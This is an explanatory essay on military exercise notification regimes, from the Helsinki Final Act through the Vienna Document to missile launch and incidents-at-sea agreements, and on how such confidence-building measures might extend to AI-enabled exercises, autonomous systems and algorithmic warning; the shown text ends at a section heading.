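# Exercise notification as a model for building military confidence around AI

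## What is an exercise notification regime, and what is it for?

An exercise notification regime is a set of rules under which states tell one another in advance about their large military exercises. A notice gives the size, place, dates and purpose of the exercise. Fuller regimes also let foreign officers observe the exercise, and let a state send inspectors within days if it doubts a notice or suspects that one is missing. The best-known regime, in Europe, began in Helsinki in 1975 with promises by thirty-five states, including the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, which made the rules much stricter over the next two decades. Diplomats call such rules confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to make war by mistake less likely by sharing information, allowing inspection or following rules of conduct.

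### Why a drill can look like an attack

An army rehearsing a big offensive and an army about to launch one do much the same things for weeks. Both call up units, send tanks forward by rail, stock fuel and ammunition, and set up field headquarters. A neighbour can watch most of this by satellite, but it cannot see the final order to attack or go home.

Attackers have used this. The Emirati military magazine Al Jundi cites the war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, as a case in which exercises hid the preparations. Wikipedia's *Military exercise* also lists the Warsaw Pact's invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Observers can also make the opposite error and take alarm at a genuine exercise, as Soviet commanders seem to have done over a NATO exercise in 1983. Western commentators did so in 2017. In *Military Exercises as Geopolitical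 Messaging in the NATO-Russia Dynamic*, Clem (2018) recalls the fear that Russia's Zapad manoeuvres would mask an invasion of the Baltic states and Poland, although Russia holds Zapad every four years. Beatrice Heuser (2018), drawing on a four-year international project about the politics of exercises, concluded that observers cannot always tell an exercise from preparations for an attack, and that the confusion might lead to a war nobody intended.

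An exercise is harder to tell apart from preparations for an attack when it is large and routine. Admiral Samuel Paparo, commander of U.S. forces in the Indo-Pacific, told a forum in Honolulu in February 2025 that China's summer exercise had grown from one brigade in 2021 to six in 2022 and 42 in 2024, with 150 naval vessels. Defense One's *China is rehearsing for war, Indo-Pacific commander says* (2025) reports that he called the drills around Taiwan "rehearsals". According to the Taipei Times (2025), he also said China was close to the point where on any given day the "fig leaf of an exercise" could hide the signs of a real operation.

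Misreading an exercise is dangerous because a frightened state may strike first. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a probability *p* that the exercise is really an attack. If it waits, it loses 100 units if the attack comes and nothing otherwise. If it strikes first, war is certain, but it loses only 40. Its expected loss from waiting is 100 × *p*, so striking first looks better once *p* passes 0.4. The numbers are invented and no cabinet decides this way, but the example shows that a state can prefer to strike first even when it thinks an attack is less likely than not. The bigger the advantage of striking first, the less suspicion it takes.

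The exercising state can make the same calculation. It sees the neighbour's forces go on alert, decides that an attack is more likely, and prepares its own troops for real combat, which confirms the neighbour's fear. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two perfectly rational players could get caught in this cycle, with a small initial chance of attack growing through a "multiplier" as each allows for the other's fear.

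### Limiting surprise, not weapons

A state can calm that neighbour through ordinary arms control, by giving up some of the weapons that make it advantageous to strike first. Or it can keep its weapons and change *p*, by giving the neighbour reasons to believe that the exercise is only an exercise. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, noted that the second approach looked odd to people who saw arms control as a road to disarmament. Measures against surprise attack need not remove any missiles. Enemies can want such measures because both would lose from a false alarm or a panic, and this shared interest, Schelling wrote, "does not depend on trust and good faith".

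Writers disagree about whether confidence building is a kind of arms control. *CSBMs in the New Europe*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts it as soft, "operational" arms control, which deals with what armies do, while hard, "structural" arms control deals with how many troops and weapons they have. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, separates the two. It defines arms control as agreeing to forgo certain weapons or uses of them, and confidence-building measures as actions, by one state or several, that build trust and prevent inadvertent conflict. The difference matters little here, because in both accounts a state under such measures keeps its tanks but accepts limits on how secretly it may move them.

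CNAS borrows a list of four types from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins:

- information-sharing and communication, such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis;
- inspections and observers;
- "rules of the road" for military operations, such as the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union regulated dangerous manoeuvres between their ships;
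- limits on military readiness and operations, for example a ban on very large exercises unless a state has announced them a year or more ahead.

Exercise notification belongs to the first type, but the European rules eventually used all four. A notice alone would not be enough, because a state that plans to attack under cover of an exercise can fill in the same form as everyone else. If states planning an attack are as likely to send a notice as states that are only exercising, receiving one should not change a neighbour's estimate of the risk of attack.

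Now suppose the rules make lying awkward. The neighbour starts with a 10 per cent suspicion of attack. Nine in ten states holding a genuine exercise send a proper notice, but only three in ten states planning an attack do, since a notice brings foreign officers to the scene and fixes a date by which the troops should be back in barracks. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented. After a notice, the neighbour's suspicion falls to about 4 per cent. After silence, it rises to about 44 per cent. Much of the regime's value comes from making unannounced exercises stand out. Nicolò Miotto of the Conflict Prevention Centre, which supports arms control for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), makes the same point in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he says that agreed measures help states to detect when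 another's behaviour departs from them.

With the losses assumed above, a 44 per cent suspicion is already high enough to make striking first look better, even though the missing notice might be a clerical error. A regime that makes silence alarming therefore needs a quick way for states to ask what is happening and to inspect, which the European states did not have in 1975.

### From Helsinki to Stockholm and Vienna

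The idea was older than Helsinki. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the superpowers open their skies to each other's reconnaissance aircraft, a proposal the Soviet Union called a scheme to legalise spying. Twenty years later the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), forerunner of the OSCE, took up exercise notices. By SIPRI's account, the negotiators first put a few military measures on the agenda to justify the word "security" in the conference's name. The Soviet Union accepted them reluctantly, because it had the stronger conventional army and real constraints would have made it harder to use that army to put pressure on its restive allies.

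The resulting chapter of the Helsinki Final Act, the *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament*, gives the purpose as reducing the danger of "misunderstanding or miscalculation of military activities" where states lack clear and timely information. States were to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The measures rested "upon a voluntary basis". The host decided whom to invite as observers and what they could see, and the Soviet Union was to announce only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European borders.

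In practice the regime worked poorly. SIPRI describes Warsaw Pact notices as incomplete and unclear, and says the Pact generally did not invite observers from NATO states. Events in Poland in 1981, when the Solidarity movement was challenging the communist government, show how little the rules constrained states. In the spring, four Warsaw Pact armies exercised there without notice, supposedly because the total stayed under 25,000 troops. In the autumn, Moscow did give notice of a manoeuvre, but it omitted the name and the strength, apparently about 100,000 troops, and described an area roughly as large as Poland. The exercises served as a threat and the notices helped to convey it, which shows that states can use notification to intimidate as easily as to reassure.

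The next round of talks opened in Stockholm in January 1984. NATO wanted notices, observers and inspections, but for a year and a half the Soviet side argued mainly for declarations against the use of force. The deadlock ended in the late summer of 1986, when Moscow, under Mikhail Gorbachev, signalled that it would accept inspectors on its soil. Delegates stopped the conference clock on 19 September to meet their deadline and adopted the text three days later. To mark the change, European texts now used the term confidence- *and security*-building measures. These had to be militarily significant, politically binding, verifiable, and applicable from the Atlantic to the Urals.

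The *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (U.S. Department of State, 1986) doubles the warning time to 42 days and lowers the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks, if they form a division or at least two brigades. The threshold is 3,000 troops for parachute drops and landings from the sea, which are natural ways to begin an invasion. From 17,000 troops upward (5,000 for landings and drops), the host must invite every other participating state to send up to two observers. It must brief them daily with maps and let them see the main combat units, so that they can confirm that the activity is "non-threatening in character". Each November, states also exchange calendars for the year ahead. They may not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless it is in the calendar, or one of more than 75,000 unless they announced it a year earlier than the calendar requires.

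Inspections gave states a way to check on each other quickly, which the Helsinki Final Act had not. A state that suspects an unannounced exercise names an area and gives its reasons. The other state must answer within 24 hours and admit a team of up to four within 36, and it may not delay by disputing the reasons. The team then has 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both, and every participating state gets its report. But no state has to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country, and it can keep inspectors out of sensitive sites. Exercises that commanders order without warning their own troops also need no advance notice, only a notification when they start.

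CSCE's *Vienna Document 1990* (1990), the first version of the Vienna Document, kept the Stockholm figures for notices and added a yearly exchange of data on the states' forces, down to the brigade or regiment. It also gave states the right to ask one another about unusual troop movements and get an answer within 48 hours. The states lowered the thresholds in 1992 and last reissued the document in 2011.

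| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 1990 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Threshold | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Observers | At the host's discretion | Mandatory invitation from 17,000 troops | Mandatory invitation |
| Inspection | None | On demand, no right of refusal | On demand, no right of refusal |
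| New in this step | The notice itself | Annual calendar, limits on the largest exercises | Yearly data exchange, questions about unusual activity |

The OSCE wrote in June 2026 that verified transparency "does not require trust to begin", which is also Schelling's view, but Miotto thinks states need some trust to negotiate such measures at all. The timing of past agreements gives Miotto some support. The Helsinki agreement came during détente, and the Stockholm talks advanced only when Gorbachev shifted his position. Once in place, though, the inspection rules made sense because the states distrusted each other. Perhaps rivals can run such a regime without trust but can rarely agree on one until relations improve.

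### Three military uses of AI

Miotto notes that the Vienna Document does not cover military uses of AI, so for now researchers have only proposed extending or copying it. CNAS offered its list of AI measures as preliminary ideas for study and did not advocate any one of them. The proposals concern three different situations.

An *AI-enabled exercise* is a military exercise in which AI systems help to plan, decide, find targets or steer vehicles. For example, a division's staff might rehearse a river crossing from its headquarters, with a few hundred people taking part and hardly any troops in the field. Software works out where photographs were taken, estimates the harm a strike would do to nearby civilians and recommends routes. Miotto lists all three among existing capabilities. Under rules based on the number of troops and tanks, the army would not have to announce this exercise, even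 if it was practising a much faster way of going to war.

*Tests and deployments of autonomous systems* involve vehicles or weapons that, once started, select some of their actions without a human operator. Miotto gives the example of a state that sends a drone with AI navigation to gather intelligence along its border. Miotto suggests that the neighbours will care less about how well the software works than about why the drone is there and whether it signals a change of military posture. CNAS adds that if such a machine opens fire, the other side may be unable to tell whether a commander meant it to, a problem that is less acute with human crews.

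In *algorithmic warning*, software judges from sensor and intelligence data whether an attack is being prepared or has begun. Paparo said in Honolulu that AI would be very good at finding the warning signs behind an exercise. Here the worried neighbour uses the AI to help set *p*. CNAS urges caution because real attacks are rare and leave little data to learn from, software often does badly in novel situations, and people tend to defer to it.

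Each case raises two questions: what would a rival learn from a notice, and why should the rival believe it? Graef (2025), writing for the European Leadership Network, argues that between states in confrontation, military transparency serves mainly to build confidence about peaceful intentions and military capacities. If a state gives notice that an armoured division will exercise with 300 tanks in a given area until a given date, its neighbour knows what to expect, and an inspector with binoculars can count the tanks. A notice about the border drone could also give an area and dates, which the neighbour could check by radar. But an inspector who walked round the aircraft could not tell what its software will do when it loses contact with its operators.

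## What exactly must a state announce, show and allow under the Vienna Document?

An inspector can check a notice of 300 tanks only if both states agree on what counts as a tank, what counts as an exercise and when the exercise begins. The Vienna Document sets these rules in numbered paragraphs, and a few words in them determine whether a large exercise needs six weeks' notice or none.

The current rules are those of the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011) plus some later decisions, but most of the content is older. The 2011 edition kept the thresholds, quotas and time limits of the OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999). In an article on the revision, also titled *Vienna Document 2011*, the OSCE wrote that states had last updated the thresholds in 1992, although European armies had shrunk since.

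The rules are politically but not legally binding, so a state that breaks them can expect complaints from the other 56 but no court case. They cover all of Europe, including Russia as far as the Urals, along with the adjoining sea and air space and the Central Asian states. American territory lies outside the zone, so the U.S. Army need not announce exercises in Texas but must follow the rules for those in Germany.

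Officers need more than the document's text to apply it, and the American armed forces have a manual. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance for the Implementation of the Vienna Document 1999 and Associated Documents* (2006) explains paragraph by paragraph how the United States interprets the 1999 edition. No other government has to accept that interpretation, but it is a good guide to where the wording is open to more than one.

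### Which exercises count

Under paragraph 40, a land exercise needs a notice if at any moment it involves at least

- 9,000 troops, including support troops, or
- 250 battle tanks, or
- 500 armoured combat vehicles, such as troop carriers, or
- 250 guns, mortars and rocket launchers with a calibre of 100 millimetres or more.

A state must give notice of an exercise that meets any one of the four thresholds, so it must announce one with 6,000 troops and 260 tanks. But the thresholds apply only to a single exercise, held in the field under a single operational command, by troops who form at least a division or two brigades or regiments.

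The Joint Chiefs of Staff read "in the field" as "out of garrison", so soldiers who take part from their barracks do not count. Troops in the field count even if the headquarters controlling them is in a barracks, as do the supply and engineer units that answer to it. An exercise involving only staffs and computers falls far below the threshold, which is one reason researchers have proposed extending the document to exercises that use AI.

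According to the manual, Washington likes the garrison rule because it "protects USG capability to use its bases in Europe as a staging area" for crises elsewhere. Two American brigades with 9,000 soldiers could fly into a military airbase and stay there without triggering a notice. If they flew into a civilian airport, they would be in the field, and the host would have to announce a concentration of troops. The host would also have to announce one if they left the airbase and gathered outside it.

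The terms "single activity" and "single operational command" matter at least as much. The Joint Chiefs of Staff interpret a single activity as a self-contained one and measure each exercise in a series against the threshold separately. Two exercises of 8,900 troops each, held side by side in the same week but under different headquarters, would need no notice. Western governments later accused Russia of using this loophole. Paragraph 46 requires a state to explain how an exercise relates to other exercises only if those are also notifiable.

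Navies and air forces have almost no duties of their own. Independent naval and air manoeuvres are exempt, and a state reports air operations only when they are part of a notifiable land exercise and it expects 200 or more flights by aircraft other than helicopters. A state must, however, give notice of any landing from the sea, by helicopter or by parachute that involves 3,000 or more troops, whether or not they form a brigade. The American manual treats the troops as ordinary land forces once the landing is over, so the 9,000-troop threshold then applies.

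### The calendar and the limits on big exercises

By 15 November each year, each state sends all the others a calendar of the notifiable exercises it expects to hold or host in the coming year. For each exercise it gives the name and purpose, the area, the dates, the expected number of troops, the states taking part, and the number and type of divisions. A state that expects none must report that too, so if it later moves a division near a border, it cannot plausibly blame a missing form.

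A state may change its planned exercises, but it must report changes no later than in the notice of the exercise and cancellations immediately. It may also hold an exercise that was not in the calendar, although states have agreed that such additions should be as few as possible.

A state does not have that latitude with exercises of more than 40,000 troops, which it must announce in the second calendar year before they take place. For example, it would have to announce a 2029 exercise by 15 November 2027 and list it again in the calendar due on 15 November 2028. If it fails to do either, it is not allowed to hold the exercise.

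Under the Stockholm rules of 1986, early announcement was the only condition for very large exercises. The Vienna Document also limits how many of them a state may hold:

| Size of exercise (any one figure is enough) | Limit for each state |
| --- | --- |
| More than 40,000 troops, 900 tanks, 2,000 armoured vehicles or 900 guns | One in three calendar years |
| More than 25,000 troops, 400 tanks, 800 armoured vehicles or 400 guns, but below the row above | Three a year, which also count towards the six below |
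| More than 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured vehicles or 300 guns, but below the rows above | Six a year |
| Any exercises above the 13,000 level, at the same time | Three |

A neighbour can judge whether a state has kept to these limits without relying on the state's stated purpose. A second exercise of 50,000 troops within three years is a breach, however reassuring the notice. The limits do not cap the total number of soldiers on exercise, though, because they do not apply to exercises below 13,000 troops. A state could run five exercises of 12,000 troops at once if it announced every one.

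### The notice

At least 42 days before the exercise starts, the host state sends a written notice to all the others, normally over the OSCE's communications network. The host must do this even if none of its own soldiers take part. A visiting army must also send a notice if its contingent reaches the threshold, so a large American exercise in Germany can produce two notices.

For land exercises, the Joint Chiefs of Staff count the notice period back from the first day of the first phase, usually the deployment, even if only a few hundred soldiers have arrived by then. If the mock battle begins on 1 September but the first trains leave on 25 August, notice is therefore due by 14 July.

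Paragraphs 43 to 46 set out what the notice must contain:

- the name and general purpose of the exercise, the states involved, the level of command in charge, and the start and end dates;
- the number of troops from each state, the formations and units down to brigade or regiment, and the numbers of tanks, armoured vehicles, anti-tank missile launchers, guns and helicopters, with details of air and naval support;
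- the area, with coordinates, and the dates, place and tactical purpose of each phase, from deployment to recovery;
- any changes from the calendar, and links to other notifiable exercises.

Most of this is easy to check. A satellite can photograph the area on the first day and again after the last to show whether the tanks are there. The purpose of an exercise is harder to check, and officers have learned to describe it blandly. The American manual tells them to report air missions in generic terms. They are to write "air to ground" and never "battlefield air interdiction", which means bombing an enemy's forces before they reach the front.

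### What observers see

The host must also invite observers from every other state when an exercise reaches 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured vehicles or 250 guns. The last two thresholds are the same as for notification. An exercise with 8,000 soldiers and 500 troop carriers therefore requires observers, but one with 12,000 soldiers and few vehicles does not. For landings and parachute drops, the threshold is 3,500 troops.

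Each of the other 56 OSCE states may send two observers, military or civilian, who have diplomatic immunity during the visit. The host could in theory have to house and guide 112 people, and it pays their costs from the meeting point onward. Observers may stay from when the exercise reaches the observation threshold until it drops below it for the last time. That period can exclude the weeks of loading trains and setting up camps, which a worried neighbour might most like to see.

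Paragraph 57 keeps the Stockholm requirement that the host give observers daily briefings, maps and a view of the main combat units. The first briefing covers the purpose and phases of the exercise and any departures from the notice. The host gives observers a programme and observation equipment, and lets them use their own binoculars, cameras and passive night-vision devices after approving the equipment. Observers should also, "whenever possible", visit units below division level and talk to commanders and soldiers. States have agreed to encourage a helicopter flight over the area, but no host has to provide one.

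The host need not show observers restricted locations, installations or defence sites, and the American manual requires US officers to refuse every request to see them. Observers may ask for changes to the programme, but they follow the host's guides and schedule. A host can therefore comply with every rule while showing observers only what it chooses.

### Snap exercises

Paragraph 41 keeps the Stockholm exception for snap exercises, which begin without advance notice to the troops involved. A state notifies other states of such an exercise only when it starts. It must invite observers only if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours, and then only to the part after the 72nd hour, while the observation thresholds are still met.

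The exception is sensible because an army cannot find out how quickly its units react to a surprise if its government published the date six weeks earlier. But the exception depends on what the troops know, so it can apply even if the general staff has planned the exercise for a year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say openly that alerts stay out of the annual calendar "even if higher headquarters preplans them".

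The text also sets no special size limit for snap exercises, and the general caps may not apply to them. The caps cover activities "subject to prior notification", the same phrase that defines what belongs in the calendar. If snap exercises stay out of the calendar because they need no prior notice, the caps would seem not to bind them either, and a state could assemble 50,000 soldiers without warning. But paragraph 41 could also be read as lifting only the 42-day deadline, leaving a snap exercise notifiable in every other way. NATO governments have since complained that Russia held very large exercises under the exception for snap exercises.

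### Inspectors and evaluation teams

Unlike observers, who go where the host takes them, inspectors choose the place. The Stockholm terms still hold. Four inspectors may enter within 36 hours of the request and stay for 48 hours, and no state has to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. The inspecting state may name an area as large as a whole army's exercise area. The team can split in two, work on the ground and from the air, and return to the same spot as often as it likes within the 48 hours. All states receive its report within 14 days.

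The Stockholm rules required a state requesting an inspection to give its reasons. The 1999 Vienna Document does not include reasons in its list of what a request must contain, and American practice is simply to cite the paragraph that allows requests. This makes it easier to inspect without accusing anyone.

Inspectors may not enter military installations, ships, vehicles or aircraft, so they can count tanks but not go inside them. The 1999 text allows them cameras, binoculars, night-vision devices and dictaphones. They need the host's consent for any other equipment, which the United States interprets to include mobile phones and satellite navigation receivers. A host can also delay an inspection by citing *force majeure*, or circumstances beyond its control, but it must explain them in detail and, if possible, estimate how long they will last. The document does not define *force majeure*,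 but the US Joint Chiefs of Staff take it to mean floods, hurricanes or an accident like Chernobyl.

The tightest limit on inspections is the quota. A state has to accept only three 48-hour inspections a year, six days in total, and the quota is the same for Malta as for European Russia. After accepting its third, a state must tell the others, so they know that nobody can demand another inspection there until January. If other states use up the quota on routine inspections in spring, they cannot demand one when something alarms them in autumn.

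Evaluation visits have a separate quota and are used to check, in peacetime barracks, the data on forces that states exchange each December. A state must accept one visit a year for every sixty units it reports, or part of sixty, up to a maximum of fifteen visits, so a state with 130 units must accept three. A team of up to three people gets one working day with a unit, and the request must arrive at least five days beforehand. If the unit is away, its state can offer a visit in the field. If the state does not, the evaluators may insist on visiting the empty barracks, which at least confirms that the unit is away.

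### Questions about unusual activity

Paragraph 16 is the only provision on troop movements without a numerical threshold. It covers militarily significant "unusual and unscheduled" activities by forces outside their normal peacetime locations when another state has a security concern about them. That state can request an explanation, and the other must reply within 48 hours. If the reply does not satisfy the worried state, it can ask for a meeting, which must take place within another 48 hours under the OSCE's chair. Either state can then call for a meeting of all participating states, again within 48 hours. That meeting may recommend steps to calm the situation, including a halt to the activity, but cannot order them.

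States rarely used the procedure in its first two decades. In *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control*, written in July 2011, von Arx (2012) counted two uses in the 1990s and three in the run-up to the August 2008 war in Georgia, one by Georgia and two by Russia. Von Arx was then the coordinator for the Vienna Document in the forum where states negotiate it. The 2008 consultations settled nothing. Most states still defended the document as a tool for early warning, and von Arx thought it widely accepted that no procedure could make up for missing political will. The small number of uses may itself be a problem, because such an unusual request looks like an accusation, and a government that is only mildly worried may prefer to wait.

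The Vienna Document also contains two gentler measures. States undertake to report hazardous military incidents quickly and to keep a contact point for them. The document encourages, but does not require, states to invite worried neighbours to see an area for themselves.

### Small exercises, reservists and new weapons

By 2011 the thresholds had become too high for the armies they were meant to cover. States considered proposals to lower them when they revised the document that year, and a resolution before the OSCE's parliamentary assembly called for lower thresholds again in June 2012, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012). That October, states adopted a narrower change, the OSCE's *Vienna Document Plus Decision No. 9/12* (2012), which requires a state with no notifiable exercise or other military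 activity in a calendar year to give notice of one major activity below the thresholds.

This decision made mandatory what states had been doing voluntarily since 2005. States must give notice in the usual form, 42 days in advance, and the decision does not extend the exception for snap exercises to these notices. But each state decides for itself which activity is significant enough, and it does not have to invite observers. A state also does not have to give notice of smaller exercises in a year when it has already held one above the threshold. The new duty therefore increases transparency most in countries with small armies, which had sent no notices before, and changes little for countries with large ones.

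States must also report some troop movements that are not exercises. If a state fills a dormant unit with more than 2,000 soldiers for more than 21 days, for example by calling up reservists, it must report this in its December data or at least 42 days ahead. The snap exception applies here too, so if the troops get no warning of a call-up, the state need only report it when it takes effect.

The first state to deploy a new type of major weapon or equipment system in the zone must also demonstrate it to representatives of all the other states within a year. Since 2011, it may do so before the formal deployment, which lets it save money by combining the demonstration with another event. Once one state has demonstrated the type, others that buy it need not do so.

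The list of systems includes battle tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, mobile bridges, combat aircraft and helicopters. For a new tank, states exchange photographs from the side, top and front, and data such as its weight, gun calibre, track width and whether it has night vision. The list has no category for drones or software. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, each state also has the sovereign right to decide whether a system is new. A tank fitted with a computer that can pick out targets would look the same in the photographs, and its owner could reasonably decide that it was not new.

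### One exercise with dates

Suppose a state plans an exercise for 14,000 troops in several brigades, with too few tanks, armoured vehicles and guns to reach any threshold. The first units leave their barracks on 1 September. The force passes 13,000 troops on 5 September, stays above that figure until 10 September, and is home by 14 September.

The state must list the exercise in its calendar by 15 November of the year before, and the exercise counts toward its limit of six a year with more than 13,000 troops. It must notify other states by 21 July, 42 days before the exercise starts on 1 September. It must send invitations at least 42 days before the observation begins, so by 25 July, though it would probably send them with the notice. Other states have until 15 August, 21 days before the observation, to name their observers, who watch from 5 to 10 September.

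If the planner cuts the force to 8,900, the state no longer has to list the exercise in its calendar, give notice of it or invite observers, and the exercise no longer counts toward the limit of six. Yet the same headquarters may be rehearsing the same attack. Adding back 100 soldiers would make notice compulsory again, but observers are required only from 13,000. A neighbour that believes the force is larger than 9,000 can still ask for an inspection, and it can ask for an explanation if the movement looks unusual. If the state holds nothing bigger all year, it must give notice of one smaller exercise, but it can choose a different one that it considers more important.

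In the third version, all 14,000 troops receive their orders at 6 a.m. on 1 September and move at once. The state sends notice and invitations that day, and replies are due within three days. If the exercise ends before 6 a.m. on 4 September, observers have no right to see any of it.

| | Planned, 14,000 troops | Planned, 8,900 troops | Snap, 14,000 troops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar | By 15 November of the year before | No entry | No entry, in the American reading |
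| Notice | By 21 July | None | 1 September, as the troops start |
| Observers | 5 to 10 September | None | Only after 72 hours, from 4 September |
| Inspection on request | Yes, if the quota allows | Yes, if the quota allows | Yes, if the quota allows |
| Explanation within 48 hours | Yes, if the activity is unusual | Yes, if the activity is unusual | Yes |

In the snap version, the neighbour's best tool is an inspection. If it sends the request at nine in the morning on 1 September, its team can enter the country by nine in the evening on 2 September, which leaves 33 hours, minus travel time, before a 72-hour exercise ends. Asking questions takes longer. A reply could come as late as nine in the morning on 3 September, a meeting with the other state as late as 5 September, and a meeting of all states as late as 7 September. By the time of those meetings, the troops would already be back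 in barracks or across the border.

Notice of a snap exercise, sent on the morning troops move, should reassure a neighbour less than notice sent well in advance, because an attacker would risk little by sending notice that late. If three inspection teams have already visited the exercising state that year, the neighbour can only ask for an explanation and wait up to two days for a reply.

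## How do notification rules for missiles, ships and rival states outside Europe differ?

The Vienna Document's deadlines suit armies, which need days or weeks to assemble. Its right to an explanation within 48 hours is little help when a ballistic missile can fly between continents in about half an hour and two warships on a collision course have minutes. States wrote other agreements for missiles and ships, and for rivals outside Europe. Most are short and between two countries, and they differ in what triggers a notice, who receives it, how much time it gives and whether anyone can check it.

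In *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026), Alberque, Pomper and colleagues compared most of these agreements for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii. They concluded that modest, clearly defined agreements about a real security worry last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail.

### Ships that meet at sea

During the 1960s the Soviet Union built an ocean-going navy, and its crews began to harass American ones by shouldering ships aside, shining lights and lasers at the bridge to blind the people steering, and disrupting exercises. American crews did some of this too. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber crashed while making dangerously low passes over the aircraft carrier USS *Essex* off Norway. Formal talks began in October 1971, and the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972.

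The agreement has no size threshold, so its rules apply whenever the two navies meet on or over the high seas. It lists forbidden behaviour and gives crews a set of signals for dangerous situations. Each side must also warn ships and aircraft three to five days before it does something hazardous, such as firing a missile into the sea. These warnings are meant for pilots and sailors who might be in the way rather than for a rival's general staff, and they give the area and time to avoid without disclosing what the hazard is.

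The agreement does not need inspectors, because a captain whose ship is shouldered aside knows a violation has occurred. The two navies meet once a year to review incidents. Alberque and colleagues report that the navies have missed only 1994, 2004 and 2014, and that the agreement still operates, renewing every three years unless one side withdraws. They suggest that it has lasted because the navies negotiated it and run it themselves, at some distance from politics. That may be right, but the navies also had an unusually clear interest in it, since either crew could drown in a collision. Many other states signed agreements modeled on it, mostly with Moscow, and CNAS has proposed a counterpart for autonomous systems.

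Rules of conduct cannot tell anyone why a fleet is there, though. Ships gathering for an attack can behave impeccably.

### A launch notice that radar can check

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to announce missile launches that would leave their own territory in the other's direction. A 1979 arms treaty would have slightly widened this commitment, but it never took effect. In May 1988 the two countries moved launch notification out of their slow talks on cutting nuclear weapons and signed a separate agreement on it by the end of the month.

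The *Agreement on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (1988) requires the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, in any direction. At least 24 hours ahead, the launching state must give the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will fall. It sends the notice through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of offices in Washington and Moscow that the two states had agreed to set up the year before. The notice stays valid for four days, so a short weather delay doesn't require a new one. For a submarine launch, the state can give the launch area as a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which keeps the submarine's position hidden. The launching state decides how large an impact area to declare, and it need not give the type of missile or the reason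 for the test.

This is much less than a Vienna Document notice contains, but the other side can check it better. Suppose Russia announces one launch from Plesetsk, in its north-west, to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula. On one of the four days, American satellites detect the heat of a missile at Plesetsk, and within minutes tracking data show where it is heading. If it is heading for Kamchatka, the notice was accurate. If five missiles rise, or the course points at Alaska, the notice would not disguise an attack. An attacker therefore gains little by sending a false notice, which makes such notices informative. A neighbour can't check notice of an army exercise in this way.

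The arrangement depends on early-warning satellites and radars, which few states have. It also depends on the missile being visible. A launch is about the most conspicuous thing a military does in peacetime, and it cannot be done indoors.

A year later the two states agreed to announce exercises of their nuclear forces. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises*, in the U.S. Department of Defense's copy, requires each side to give 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each calendar year. The text does not define "major", list what the notice must contain or provide for observers. A state that holds three such exercises need announce only one, so the lack of a notice for the other two is no cause for worry or reassurance. The OSCE's 2012 decision on smaller exercises has the same weakness.

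### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was larger than the rockets Russian radar crews were used to seeing from there, and it climbed to more than 1,400 kilometres. It looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine to the crew of the early-warning radar at Olenegorsk, near Murmansk. An attack could plausibly begin with a single missile, because a nuclear explosion high above Russia could blind its radars before a larger salvo.

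The alarm went up the chain of command to President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase that connects the president to the nuclear forces. Officers followed the rocket for several minutes until they could see that it was heading away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch, as the scientists had planned. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time.

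Weeks before the launch, Norway had notified about thirty states in writing, including Russia, but officials in Moscow did not pass the information on to the radar crews.

People still disagree about how dangerous this was. In the most alarming accounts, Russia was minutes away from deciding whether to launch. Sceptics reply that the crews tracked one rocket, saw it fly away and launched nothing. Some of them suspect that Yeltsin, who was losing soldiers and popularity in Chechnya, exaggerated the danger. Either way, the notice failed, because a notice reduces only the suspicion of people who have read it. The letter may have reassured a diplomat in Moscow, but the officer at the radar screen had the same *p* as if Norway had never written.

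Russia and the United States then tried to get the information to the people who judge alarms. In June 2000, following an earlier joint statement by Clinton and Yeltsin, they signed a memorandum to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Sixteen Americans and nineteen Russians were to staff it day and night and share what each country's warning systems detected, including launches by third countries. In a case like the one in 1995, a Russian officer could have asked an American in the same room what U.S. systems had detected.

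The centre never opened. Talks stalled in 2001 over money, liability and tax, while the Bush administration gave priority to missile defence. Russia refused to carry out a related agreement on launch notices while the United States continued missile defence work with NATO in Europe. The two sides kept talking under Obama but gave up after Russia violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Alberque and colleagues reasonably count the centre among the ambitious schemes that failed, but it was also the only proposal that dealt directly with the fault of 1995. The simpler 1988 agreement survived but didn't fix that fault, because a notice that arrives at a risk reduction centre still has to reach the radar crews.

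### What survived New START

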